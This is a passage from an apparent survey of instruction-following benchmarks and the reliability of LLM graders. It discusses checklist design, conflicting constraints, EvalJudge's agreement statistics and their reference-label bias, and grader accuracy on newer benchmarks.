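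Users also expect things they don't mention. Someone who asks about the warranty on a toaster wants the right answer, but the constraint in RealInstruct is only to "provide information" on it, and a made-up warranty arguably does that. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) adds a requirement to every checklist that includes addressing the request directly without off-topic material. It also tests finding requirements by looking at what makes candidate answers fail. The resulting lists read less naturally than lists taken directly from the request, but they worked better for training a model. Adding unstated requirements brings a score closer to whether the user would be satisfied, but it also mixes other failures, such as factual errors, into a score meant to measure whether models do what users explicitly ask.

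Sometimes a literal list of constraints would be wrong. One RealInstruct user asked for a brochure on anger that covered how to "communicate more effectively and get angry". In the constraint list, this becomes managing anger, which is surely what the user meant.

### Constraints that depend on one another

A plain list implies that every constraint always applies. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, introduced ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions, many of which contain steps or conditions. One is to describe the *Mona Lisa* in under 100 words and then add more detail. If the painting contains an animal, the rest should be in Chinese and focus on the animal. If it doesn't, the rest should cover the year of the painting, then its background, then its impact. The painting contains no animal, so a checklist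 that included "Write in Chinese" would count a correct answer as wrong.

ComplexBench's authors wrote yes/no questions by hand for the branch that applies, ten of them in this case, and recorded which questions depend on which. A step depends on the steps before it, and everything in a branch depends on choosing that branch. If $r_q$ is 1 when the answer to question $q$ is "yes" and 0 otherwise, and $\mathrm{Dep}(q)$ is the set of questions that $q$ depends on, the adjusted result is

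$$r'_q = r_q \prod_{p \in \mathrm{Dep}(q)} r_p$$

Suppose the grader answers "no" to only one question, whether the further description starts with the year. The four questions about the background and the impact depend on that one, so their answers also become "no", and the score falls from 9 to 5 out of 10.

This adjustment changes the share of questions passed but not instruction-level accuracy, because a single "no" already fails the whole answer. Wen and colleagues compared the share of questions passed with human preferences on 500 pairs of answers, where people could choose either answer or a tie. The adjusted scores matched the human choice in 61.4% of pairs and the unadjusted scores in 57.4%. The difference is 20 pairs, which is modest support for the method.

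Wen and colleagues sampled 300 instructions from individual users of a large chat service and 300 from businesses. The individuals' instructions had fairly simple structures, and the conditional and nested ones came from businesses. A plain list of constraints is therefore probably good enough for most of RealInstruct and WildIFEval.

### Constraints of unequal importance

Instruction-level accuracy counts a blog post on the wrong subject and one that runs ten words over the limit as equal failures. *CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 Chinese instructions, labels each requirement as primary or secondary. An answer fails if it misses any primary requirement. Otherwise, its score is $0.5 + 0.5A$, where $A$ is the share of secondary requirements it meets, and it passes if the score is above 0.8. Meeting two of three secondary requirements is therefore enough, but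 three of five is not. The researchers say they based the threshold on user feedback.

GPT-4o met every requirement on 65.3% of the instructions and passed 73.5% under the priority rule. About a quarter of its failures under the strict rule were therefore minor enough to pass under the priority rule.

Whether users would also forgive these failures depends on which constraints are labelled secondary. One CFBench instruction asks for an account of the 2024 shooting at a Trump rally. The subject and the points to cover are primary, while the 500-word limit and five other requirements are secondary. An answer could break the word limit and one other secondary requirement and still pass. A casual reader may not mind, but someone who has to paste the text into a form that accepts only 500 words would. You can rarely tell from a request which kind of user wrote it, so strict scoring has the advantage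 of not requiring a guess.

Models generated CFBench's checklists, and professional annotators revised them. Three inspectors then rated 93% of 100 sampled checklists as high quality, so some lists remain faulty even after human revision.

### Constraints that conflict

Sometimes two constraints contradict each other, so no answer can meet them all. Zhang and colleagues say such contradictions are prevalent in online logs. RealInstruct's review guidelines don't mention contradictions, so requests that contain them may be among the impossible ones that remain in the test set.

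He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle requests with conflicting constraints in *ConInstruct*. They wrote 100 basic instructions and had GPT-4o add six types of constraint to each. GPT-4o then wrote new constraints that contradict existing ones, such as "at least 10 sentences" for an email that must have exactly five. Annotators corrected the results and revised unclear conflicts, such as a request for a "brief" email that must also be 150 to 200 words. Adding one conflict at a time gave 864 contradictory instructions.

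Models are good at finding these conflicts when asked to. GPT-4o had an average F1 score of 84.9% at detecting whether an instruction contains a conflict, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 87.3%. But when the researchers simply gave GPT-4o instructions with one or two conflicts, it answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out the conflict in 45% of cases, asking the user what to do in 36% and choosing a solution itself in 9%.

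When constraints conflict, asking the user for clarification is usually the most helpful response, but it would fail a checklist. Getting models to ask only when they should is also hard. When prompted to look for conflicts and ask about them, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96% of instructions with one conflict, but also on 40% of those with none.

When models answer a request despite contradictory constraints, they tend to favor the later one. GPT-4o met 87% of the original constraints when nothing contradicted them, 65% when the contradicting constraint came before the original, and 44% when it came after. A user who changes their mind partway through a message may well want the model to follow the later constraint, but an answer that does so still fails a checklist that includes both, as does one that follows the earlier constraint.

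## How a model grades one constraint, and the first test against human annotators

In RealInstruct, Ferraz and colleagues use GPT-4-Turbo to check an answer against the request's list of constraints. They give the model one constraint at a time, so grading an answer to a request with four constraints takes four calls.

### What the grader receives and returns

Each call gives GPT-4-Turbo directions and two worked examples, followed by the user's instruction, one constraint and the assistant's answer. GPT-4-Turbo replies with a short reason and then a verdict, either "Constraint followed" or "Constraint not followed".

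Both worked examples use the same email, in which someone invites friends to a get-together, asks about dietary restrictions and says guests can bring board games or cards. In the first example, the constraint is to ask about dietary restrictions, and the sample verdict is "followed". In the second, the constraint is "Don't mention anything about bringing anything", and the sample verdict is "not followed" because of the board games. A hurried reader could easily pass the email on this second constraint because it never asks anyone to bring food or drink. The example therefore pushes the grader towards a strict, literal reading.

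Under the directions, the grader must also fail a constraint if the answer doesn't perform the main task, for example if it gives only an overview of a story that the user wanted in full. An overview with the right tone and setting would fail on those constraints too. This prevents a useless answer from earning credit for its details, but it also turns one failure into several, which lowers constraint-level accuracy.

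GPT-4-Turbo wrote an average of 46 tokens per constraint for its reason and verdict together (a token is a word or part of a word). It read about 700 tokens per constraint, many of them directions and examples that were repeated each time.

### The variants

Asking for a reason before the verdict is a form of *chain-of-thought* prompting. A language model writes its reply from left to right, so the reason can affect the verdict only if it comes first. To find out how much this helps, Ferraz and colleagues also tried prompting for the verdict alone, again one constraint at a time.

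Another variant gives the grader the whole list of constraints and asks for a reason and a verdict on each. This takes less compute because the grader reads the instruction and the answer only once. But the grader has to avoid mixing up the constraints, and its verdict on one may affect its verdict on the next.

The all-at-once prompt also has one worked example instead of two, and the verdict-only prompt leaves out the rule about the main task. That rule could therefore account for part of any difference in scores between the prompts with and without reasoning.

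The last variant is a small model trained to grade. Mistral 7B answered the requests in RealInstruct's validation set, and GPT-4-Turbo graded the answers on all 2,500 constraints and gave reasons, which cost about $30. The researchers then used LoRA to train Mistral to reproduce those reasons and verdicts. LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. Training took about three and a half hours on eight GPUs. Nobody checked GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts or the constraint lists behind them, so Mistral may also have learned GPT-4-Turbo's mistakes.

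### The EvalJudge test

Earlier tests compared model graders with people on two constructed benchmarks, InFoBench (Qin and colleagues) and FollowBench (Jiang and colleagues). On FollowBench, the GPT-4 grader agreed with experts more often (88%) than the experts agreed with each other (85%). EvalJudge, which Ferraz and colleagues built in 2024 from RealInstruct's test set, appears to be the first such test on constraints from logged requests.

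EvalJudge has 294 instructions with 982 constraints. Each instruction has one answer, from either Mistral 7B or Vicuna 7B. According to the reference labels, the answers satisfy 81.4% of the constraints, which leaves about 183 violations.

RealInstruct's full test set has eight more instructions and 73 more constraints than EvalJudge. If those eight instructions account for all the extra constraints, they average about nine each, so EvalJudge leaves out some of the longest lists, possibly because the annotation form seems to have had a fixed number of slots for constraints.

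Two pools of native English-speaking annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, independently labelled every constraint. They answered yes or no for each one and wrote a brief justification. Each pool cost $300, and Ferraz and colleagues estimate the average pay at $16.90 an hour. If all the money went to the annotators, they spent about 3.6 minutes on each instruction, including reading the answer and judging three or four constraints. The guidelines estimated five minutes and advised anyone who often needed less than three to be more careful.

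The authors then labelled all the constraints themselves, under the same guidelines. They reviewed a label again if GPT-4, the best GPT-4-Turbo variant and the two pools didn't all agree, which happened for 28.3% of the constraints, or about 278. The paper uses the labels after this review as the reference and calls them "Expert".

The human annotators and the model graders worked under slightly different conditions. The annotators' form displayed the number of words and sentences in each answer, but the grading prompt does not. RealInstruct has 28 constraints on the number of words, so this should affect only a few percent of the verdicts. The guidelines also encouraged annotators to search the web. Their worked example is an essay that has to "demonstrate familiarity with Taiwan's issues" and wrongly says that the United States recognizes Taiwan as a sovereign state. The sample justification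 cites a news report that contradicts the essay. A grader without web access has to rely on what it learned in training. The grading prompt also has a rule about the main task that the annotators' guidelines don't include, so a grader could follow its directions correctly and still disagree with the annotators.

### Results and cost

The table gives the published results. F1 measures how well each set of verdicts matches the authors' labels, and kappa measures how well each set agrees with a majority vote of the two pools and the authors.

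| | Macro F1 (%) | F1 on violations (%) | Kappa with majority vote | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator pool 1 | 85.1 | 75.9 | 0.77 | $300 |
| Annotator pool 2 | 80.0 | 66.9 | 0.66 | $300 |
| GPT-4, verdict only | 73.7 | 54.9 | 0.42 | $19.50 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, all at once | 72.0 | 48.5 | 0.36 | $4.40 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, verdict only | 72.6 | 54.8 | 0.46 | $6.50 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with reasoning | 79.0 | 65.5 | 0.50 | $8.30 |
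| GPT-3.5-Turbo, verdict only | 51.3 | 16.6 | 0.09 | $1.00 |
| Mistral 7B, verdict only | 50.4 | 11.4 | 0.02 | – |
| Mistral 7B, with reasoning | 53.7 | 21.9 | 0.18 | – |
| Mistral 7B, trained | 63.3 | 39.5 | 0.28 | – |
| Zephyr 7B, verdict only | 48.1 | 2.2 | 0.05 | – |
| Zephyr 7B, with reasoning | 48.2 | 10.4 | 0.03 | – |
| Vicuna 7B, verdict only | 47.2 | 1.4 | 0.12 | – |
| Vicuna 7B, with reasoning | 52.1 | 10.2 | 0.04 | – |

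(The all-at-once cost is $4.10 in Ferraz and colleagues' main results, but their token counts give $4.40.)

GPT-4-Turbo with reasoning has the highest scores of any model and comes within a point of the second pool on macro F1. Without reasoning, it does about as well as the older GPT-4 at a third of the price. The researchers did not test GPT-4 with reasoning, which would have cost about $24, so GPT-4's lower score may be due to the prompt rather than the model.

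Without training, the small open models of 2024 were poor graders. They found so few violations that they did little better than a grader that passes everything, which has a macro F1 of 44.9%. Ferraz and colleagues report that training improved Mistral's macro F1 by a relative 26% over the verdict-only prompt. The improvement is 18% over Mistral with reasoning, which is a fairer comparison because the trained model also gives reasons. Even this may overstate the benefit of training, since the trained model learned from verdicts on Mistral's answers, and Mistral wrote some of the answers in EvalJudge.

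These results are less clear on whether to grade constraints together or one at a time. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that grading them individually works better, and kappa supports this (0.46 individually, 0.36 all at once). But the all-at-once F1 scores cannot describe all 982 constraints. A macro F1 of 72.0% and an F1 of 48.5% on violations imply an F1 of 95.5% on satisfied constraints. To get these scores on 982 constraints, the grader would have to correctly mark about 863 as satisfied, but only 799 are. The same problem affects Zephyr without reasoning and both versions of Vicuna. The researchers may have left out cases where a grader gave no usable verdict. If so, these rows cover fewer constraints than the others.

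Model graders are much cheaper than human annotators. GPT-4-Turbo with reasoning cost less than one cent per constraint, compared with about 31 cents for a pool of annotators. At those rates, grading five models on all of RealInstruct would cost about $45 with GPT-4-Turbo and $1,600 with one pool. Qin and colleagues compared costs on 50 instructions answered by five models. GPT-4 graded the answers for $19.40, crowd workers for $187.50 and three experts for $1,416. The $300 in EvalJudge leaves out the authors' own time, even though their labels serve as the reference.

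### Whether the grader is reliable

Ferraz and colleagues call GPT-4-Turbo with reasoning a "reliable alternative to human evaluation". Their main evidence is that its kappa with the authors' labels is 0.58, close to the second pool's 0.60. They don't report the first pool's kappa, but readers can calculate it from the published scores.

Suppose a grader gives $E$ wrong verdicts in total and $T$ correct ones on one class, such as violations. Its F1 on that class is then $2T/(2T+E)$. If $F_v$ and $F_s$ are its F1 scores on violated and satisfied constraints, the 982 verdicts add up as

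$$E\left(1 + \frac{F_v}{2(1-F_v)} + \frac{F_s}{2(1-F_s)}\right) = 982$$

For GPT-4-Turbo with reasoning, $F_v$ is 0.655 and $F_s$ is 0.925, so it gave about 121 wrong verdicts, compared with about 90 for the first pool and 112 for the second. It therefore did about as well as the second pool and clearly worse than the first. The first pool's kappa with the authors is about 0.70.

The two pools of annotators also set a low standard. Their kappa with each other is 0.44, and they disagreed on about 161 constraints, or one in six. Some constraints are hard for anyone to judge. One user wanted job titles for a customer support specialist, and the list requires them to be "more compelling" than the original. Two careful readers could easily differ on that. But the annotators spent 3.6 minutes per instruction, so haste must explain some of the disagreement too. Matching them is not much of an achievement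 if haste is the main cause. If the constraints are ambiguous, no grader could agree with everyone, and any failure rate depends partly on whose reading the benchmark uses.

The kappas in the table overstate how well people do, because each pool's vote counts toward the majority it is compared with. The authors' labels count toward that majority too, which partly explains their kappa of 0.93. With three votes, their label differs from the majority only when both pools disagree with it.

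### Reference labels that depend on the graders

The authors also used verdicts from GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo with reasoning to help choose which reference labels to review, which probably raised both graders' scores. Suppose both pools and the authors judge that an answer meets a constraint, but GPT-4-Turbo judges that it doesn't. The authors then review their label. If they change it, GPT-4-Turbo's verdict becomes correct; otherwise its score stays the same. But if both graders make the same mistake as both pools, the disagreement rule doesn't trigger a review, and if the authors made that mistake too, the graders' wrong verdicts count as correct.

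Medical researchers know this problem from studies of diagnostic tests, where they call the practice *discrepant resolution*. In its guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against estimating a test's accuracy from results revised in this way. It also warns that a reference that incorporates the new test is likely to be biased in that test's favor. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that researchers typically advise against the practice because it gives biased estimates. The FDA's conditions for an unbiased estimate include checking at least some of the cases where the methods agree. For EvalJudge, that would mean reviewing a sample of the roughly 704 constraints on which both pools and both graders gave the same verdict.

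The published figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. The majority vote differs from the authors' labels on about 21 constraints, where the authors overruled both pools. Each grader's F1 scores and kappa show roughly how often its labels matched the authors' on those 21. The estimates below could be off by a few constraints because the figures are rounded.

| | Differs from the authors | Differs from the majority vote | Sides with the authors on the 21 |
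|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, verdict only | 155 | 149 | 7 |
| GPT-4, verdict only | 126 | 136 | 15 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with reasoning | 121 | 140 | 20 |

When the authors overruled both pools, GPT-4-Turbo with reasoning had almost always given the same label as the authors. The verdict-only version, which played no part in selecting labels for review, matched them only about a third of the time. If the majority vote were the reference, macro F1 would fall from 79.0% to about 75% with reasoning and stay near 73% without it, so the benefit of reasoning would shrink from about six points to two.

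This pattern may have arisen because the authors and a grader that reasons both noticed violations that hurried annotators overlooked. In that case, the authors' labels are better than the majority vote, and 79.0% is the right figure. The authors didn't generally defer to the graders. On about 117 of the 278 constraints they reviewed, the two pools agreed but at least one grader differed, and the authors kept the pools' verdict on roughly 97 of those.

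The paper doesn't say whether the reviewers could see the graders' verdicts or reasons. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how a model's suggestions affect annotators. In the study, 410 crowd workers labeled themes in community conversations, such as why people had or hadn't been vaccinated, either unaided or with labels suggested by a model. The suggestions didn't make the workers faster, but the workers adopted many of them, and the models scored significantly higher when evaluated against the resulting labels. Researchers reviewing their own benchmark should be harder to sway than crowd workers, but if they saw the verdicts, they too would be judging unclear cases with a suggested answer in front of them.

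A better procedure for deciding whether a model can replace annotators would keep people's labels separate from the model's. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes one that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples. The procedure leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the model and that annotator each match the others. This avoids comparing people with a majority that includes their own votes. For each annotator, a statistical test checks whether the model matches the others better than that annotator does, after a small allowance for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it does better in at least half of these comparisons. At least one model passed on nine of ten data sets, so the standard is demanding but achievable. EvalJudge has enough labels for this test if the authors' original labels, from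 before the second review, still exist.

Ferraz and colleagues report one result with a fully independent reference. They had GPT-4 grade Mistral's answers to IFEval, where programs determine the correct verdicts, and its macro F1 was 62.9%, compared with 73.7% on EvalJudge. Some of this gap must come from the constraints, since language models are bad at counting words and many IFEval constraints require it. Only 6.3% of RealInstruct's constraints belong to IFEval's types, so the lower figure is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 grades answers to ordinary requests.

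EvalJudge also contains no answers from GPT-4, although RealInstruct uses GPT-4-Turbo to grade them. Ferraz and colleagues acknowledge that bias could partly explain GPT-4's high constraint-level accuracy, because earlier studies found that GPT-4 tends to favor its own writing. EvalJudge can't detect this bias because its answers come from two 7B models. It also can't show how well GPT-4-Turbo finds a stronger model's violations, which are rarer and perhaps subtler. Later tests of graders examine other weaknesses. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), for example, adds a "partial" label between yes and no.

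## What later tests show about where graders fail

EvalJudge tested graders from 2023 and 2024. Four tests from 2026 cover newer graders, and their main scores range from 56%, barely better than chance, to about 95%, as good as people. Much of that range comes from how the researchers chose their cases.

### Cases on which graders disagree

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported the lowest scores. It tested graders on 3,486 constraints from six benchmarks, including InFoBench, ComplexBench and CFBench, with answers from nine open models.

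Models produced the labels in three stages. Four graders (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) first marked each answer against its whole checklist, and the researchers discarded every constraint on which all four agreed. The same four then judged each remaining constraint again, this time giving reasons. If all four agreed, their verdict became the label, and the constraint went into the "easy" part (2,034 constraints). Otherwise, two models that reason at length before answering, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the graders' reasons and gave their own verdicts. If these two agreed, the constraint went into the "hard" part (1,452 constraints). If not, the researchers dropped it.

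| Grader | Balanced accuracy, easy (%) | Balanced accuracy, hard (%) | Role in making the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7 | One of the four graders |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 | None |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 63.1 | One of the four graders |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3 | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 73.6 | Decided the hard labels |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6 | 75.9 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0 | None |
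| o3 | – | 84.8 | Decided the hard labels |

The hard constraints are only about 7% of the 20,685 in the checklists, so the hard scores don't show how often graders err in ordinary use. The selection also puts the four original graders at a disadvantage. Because they disagreed on every hard constraint, one to three of them were wrong each time, and their average accuracy on those verdicts had to be between 25% and 75%, however good they were. GPT-4o took no part in the labelling, so its 56.0% is more informative than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 55.7%.

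The selection may have helped o3, which was partly scoring itself. But DeepSeek-R1 decided the same labels and got only 73.6% when judging without the other graders' reasons. Gemini 3 Pro had no role in the labelling and came within two points of o3, which suggests a good grader can handle many of these cases.

The benchmark's labels limit how high any grader can score. Two people checked a random sample of 160 labels from both parts and agreed with 85% of them (kappa 0.70). A grader that always matched people would therefore score about 85%, so the benchmark is not much use for comparing the best graders.

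### Missed violations and unstable verdicts

*IF-RewardBench* is a better guide to ordinary grading, because people supplied most of its labels and the researchers didn't look for constraints that graders disagree on. The finished benchmark keeps 842 of its 2,459 balanced instructions, with 6,011 answers from 16 models. Two annotators from a group of 22 college students judged each answer against each constraint, and an inspector checked samples of their work. The answers satisfy 74.6% of the constraints. Other people later graded the same answers to provide a human score for comparison.

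| | F1 on satisfied constraints | F1 on violations | Ranking of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.801 | 0.151 | 0.094 |

The graders differ much more on violations than on satisfied constraints. With this mix of labels, a grader that marked every constraint as violated would get an F1 of about 0.4 on violations, which is higher than Llama 3.3 70B's score. The method used for EvalJudge also gives rough estimates of error rates from these F1 scores. By these estimates, Gemini 3 Pro missed about 40% of violations and wrongly flagged about 5% of satisfied constraints. People missed about 32% of violations and had a similar false-alarm rate, while DeepSeek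 V3.2 missed more than 60% of violations. The estimates treat the F1 scores as if they came from pooled verdicts, although the researchers calculated F1 for each instruction and then averaged the results.

The last column of the table measures whether a grader puts several answers to the same instruction in the right order, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for an unrelated one. Graders ranked answers better when they checked each constraint (a tau of 0.422 for GLM-4.6) than when they compared two answers overall (0.270). They also ranked answers from stronger models less accurately, a weakness that EvalJudge couldn't reveal.

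*MCJudgeBench* adds a "partial" label to the usual "yes" and "no". It uses 141 instructions from InFoBench and ComplexBench, with answers from a small Qwen model. Annotators labelled 555 of the 653 constraints "yes", 65 "no" and 33 "partial". One instruction was to write two sentences without the letter "e", and the model wrote "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The first sentence has no "e" and the second has four. The annotators chose "no", but "partial" would also be defensible.

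A grader that always answered "yes" would be right on 85.0% of these constraints. The researchers tested seven models, four of them both with and without reasoning, and three of the eleven set-ups beat that figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, 85.8%. The ranking changes when the graders are scored by macro F1, which here is the average of the F1 scores for three labels. The always-yes grader would get 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning came first with 0.64, although its accuracy was 82.8%.

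Most graders labelled partially satisfied constraints "yes" more often than "partial". This suggests that partial failures will often pass in benchmarks with only two verdicts, although 33 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

Each grader also judged the same answers five times, with the randomness in its output turned on. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning changed its verdict at least once on 2.9% of the constraints, GPT-5.2 on 9.5% and the small Llama 3.2 3B on 35.4%. Reasoning improved macro F1 for all four models tested with and without it, but it made three of them less consistent. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of changed verdicts rose from 2.9% to 14.1%.

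Trivial changes to the prompt, such as reordering the constraints, altered 3% to 11% of verdicts, depending on the grader. These changes corrected errors about as often as they introduced them. A model's average over hundreds of requests should therefore move little, but the result for any single request is less dependable.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reported the highest scores. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 human labels on long outputs from AI agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on research reports, and GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% on records of coding sessions. The human labellers averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, which they had helped to set. But the researchers had removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to check, and graders on a benchmark of logged requests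 have to judge many criteria of that kind.

A recent model isn't necessarily a good grader. In October 2026, Goldstein and colleagues tested the open model Gemma 4 31B, which grades LIFT-Bench, on 305 human-labelled constraints. Its macro F1 was 0.73, while a grader that passed everything would have scored 0.43. GPT-4-Turbo scored higher on EvalJudge in 2024, at 79.0%, but the two sets differ too much for a close comparison. The LIFT-Bench sample is balanced by the grader's own verdicts, so it probably contains more difficult cases than an ordinary sample.

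### Why human agreement varies so much

The two pools of annotators in EvalJudge had a kappa of only 0.44, so many of the graders' "errors" there may be reasonable readings. Annotators in *MCJudgeBench* had a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two annotators) of 0.88, which is too high for reasonable differences in reading to explain the graders' errors.

The 0.88 rests on very little data. Three annotators labelled the same 10% of the instructions, which is about 14 instructions and 65 constraints. If the sample had the same mix of labels as the full set, two annotators would agree by chance on about 73.5% of the constraints. A single disagreement would then lower their kappa by

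$$\frac{1/65}{1 - 0.735} \approx 0.06$$

The three pairs of annotators had kappas of 0.81, 0.89 and 0.93, which correspond to roughly three, two and one disagreements. A few more difficult constraints in the sample would have changed the result considerably.

The constraints also differ. *MCJudgeBench* uses yes/no questions that benchmark developers wrote to be checkable, and it excludes types of task that tend to depend on cultural background. EvalJudge's constraints come from real users, and some are vague.

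How much annotators agree also depends on the procedure. In *IF-RewardBench*, kappa was 0.67 when annotators first judged the answers and 0.87 when they later cross-checked the judgments. The constraints were the same, but in the second pass the annotators were reviewing existing labels and removing ambiguous comparisons. Similarly, the 0.81 in *RuVerBench* comes from trained annotators working on criteria that had already passed a check for ambiguity. The first-pass 0.67 is probably the best indication of how well careful people agree on varied constraints before anyone resolves the difficult cases.

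Annotators can also agree closely because they share a convention. One instruction in *MCJudgeBench* asks for a video game's age rating and an explanation of no more than 50 characters. The model gave only the rating. The annotators marked the length limit as violated because there was no explanation, but a literal reader could pass it, since zero characters is fewer than 50. A grader that hasn't learned the annotators' convention would be marked wrong for reading the limit literally.

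### Which constraints graders get wrong

How hard a constraint is to grade depends partly on the grader. The next table gives plain accuracy, in percent, for four graders on some of the constraint types in RubricEval.

| | GPT-4o | Qwen3 235B | o3-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on quantity | 68.7 | 78.6 | 88.6 | 86.6 |
| Order of items | 61.3 | 80.0 | 89.3 | 94.7 |
| Format and structure | 66.8 | 75.9 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
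| Style and tone | 79.0 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 87.0 |
| Role or persona | 72.0 | 71.1 | 77.6 | 81.6 |
| Completing the task | 66.3 | 73.5 | 72.4 | 86.6 |
| All types | 71.2 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 86.2 |

GPT-4o did badly on quantity and order, which a program can often check, and better on tone. o3-mini did better on quantity and order than on tone. All the graders gave a reason before their verdict, but o3-mini also works through the problem at length first, which helps with counting. Newer graders are therefore less likely to miscount. Of the four graders, all but GPT-4o did worse on role and persona than on all constraint types combined.

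*IF-RewardBench* also found that its graders did best on numbers and format. They did worst on style and on "situation" constraints, which require understanding the social context, and the gaps between graders and people were also widest there. It used human labels, so it is better evidence on style than RubricEval, where a misreading of tone shared by o3 and DeepSeek-R1 would be counted as correct. In the Twitter example, a good modern grader should find the hashtags easily but have more trouble deciding whether the joke is mean.

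Constraints that depend on a condition or an earlier step are harder to grade than plain ones. Graders also have trouble with constraints that require comparing the answer with a text the user supplied. In *MCJudgeBench*, these were among the constraints on which several commercial graders most often changed their verdict when the prompt or the answer was reworded.

Peng and colleagues read the graders' explanations for their wrong verdicts and found two common mistakes. Some graders passed a criterion after finding evidence for only part of it, which produces a miss. Others added a requirement that the criterion didn't contain, such as particular wording, which produces a false alarm. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding sessions, where it treated optional steps as compulsory, and too lenient on research reports. A correction estimated on one benchmark may therefore not carry over to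 another.

### One constraint per call, with reasoning first

EvalJudge left unclear whether a grader should judge constraints together or separately. Pan and colleagues compared both methods, with and without reasoning, on a sample from the easy and hard parts. The figures are balanced accuracy in percent.

| | Qwen2.5 32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list, verdict only | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| Whole list, with reasoning | 69.9 | 70.4 |
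| One constraint per call, verdict only | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| One constraint per call, with reasoning | 77.4 | 82.2 |

Reasoning and separate calls each add 7 to 12 points, but the benchmark's design exaggerates the benefit of separate calls. It includes only constraints on which whole-list grading had produced disagreement, and GPT-4.1 was one of the graders involved. The labels in the easy part are the verdicts GPT-4.1 gave on its second look, with reasons, so its score of 95.7% there when grading one constraint at a time with reasoning is unsurprising. Qwen2.5 32B had no part in the labelling, so its gain of 7.5 points from separate calls (69.9% to 77.4%) is better evidence, though it also comes from cases that had caused trouble for whole-list grading.

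RuVerBench avoids both problems. Every grader tested lost accuracy on coding sessions when given four or five criteria in a call, often by more than ten points. On research reports, the changes were small and mixed. The coding sessions average 49,400 tokens and the reports 7,100. Answers to everyday requests are usually shorter than either, so grading their constraints together may reduce accuracy only slightly. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a study of grading open-ended answers, also found that grading in batches used fewer calls but generally made the verdicts worse.

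The choice of grader and grading method can change a benchmark's result. Pan and colleagues had three graders score the same answers by Qwen2.5 7B to CFBench instructions. When the graders judged all the constraints at once without reasoning, GPT-5.1 marked 55% of them as satisfied and GPT-4o marked 80%. When the graders judged one constraint per call with reasoning, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%. The gap was smaller, but a developer could still raise a model's score by 12 points by choosing a more lenient grader.

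A smaller gap doesn't prove that the graders became more accurate, because they might have converged on the same mistakes. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) documents a case of this. Claude Opus 5.5 clarified the grading guidelines of three benchmarks without access to the human labels. Five graders then agreed more with one another, but no more with people than before. Separate calls and reasoning also raised accuracy on RubricEval, which makes a real improvement more likely in their case.

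Showing the grader less text can also help. In LIFT-Bench, each constraint applies to one section of a document, and Goldstein and colleagues found that their grader did better when it received only that section. This is harder for a constraint such as tone, which applies to the whole answer.

Asking the same grader several times and taking the majority verdict helps modestly, but not with a constraint that the grader misreads every time. On *IF-RewardBench*, five votes raised GLM-4.6's ranking score from 0.422 to 0.484, but Qwen3 32B's only from 0.285 to 0.296. More than seven votes brought no further improvement. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit came within three to five votes.

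### Programs for counts and format

The case for program checks remains strong even with newer graders. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models grade answers to IFEval, whose programs supply the correct verdicts. The graders' accuracy ranged from 81% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91% for GPT-5. Some disagreements may be mistakes by the programs, as in the earlier example of the bold text about cake, but such mistakes are unlikely to explain GPT-5's 9% error rate.

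Benchmarks such as ComplexBench and LIFT-Bench use both programs and a model grader. In LIFT-Bench, programs check a section's language, letter case, emojis and how often certain words occur, while Gemma 4 31B judges the content, tables and lists.

Hybrid checking can be useful for logged requests, even though only 6.3% of RealInstruct's constraints belong to IFEval's types. That is about 66 constraints, and if each is in a different request, they affect 22% of the 302 requests. Under instruction-level accuracy, a wrong verdict on any one of them can change the result for the whole request. Someone has to turn each user's wording into a check, which is easy for "under 100 words" but for "a couple of short paragraphs" requires deciding what counts as short.

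### Panels of graders

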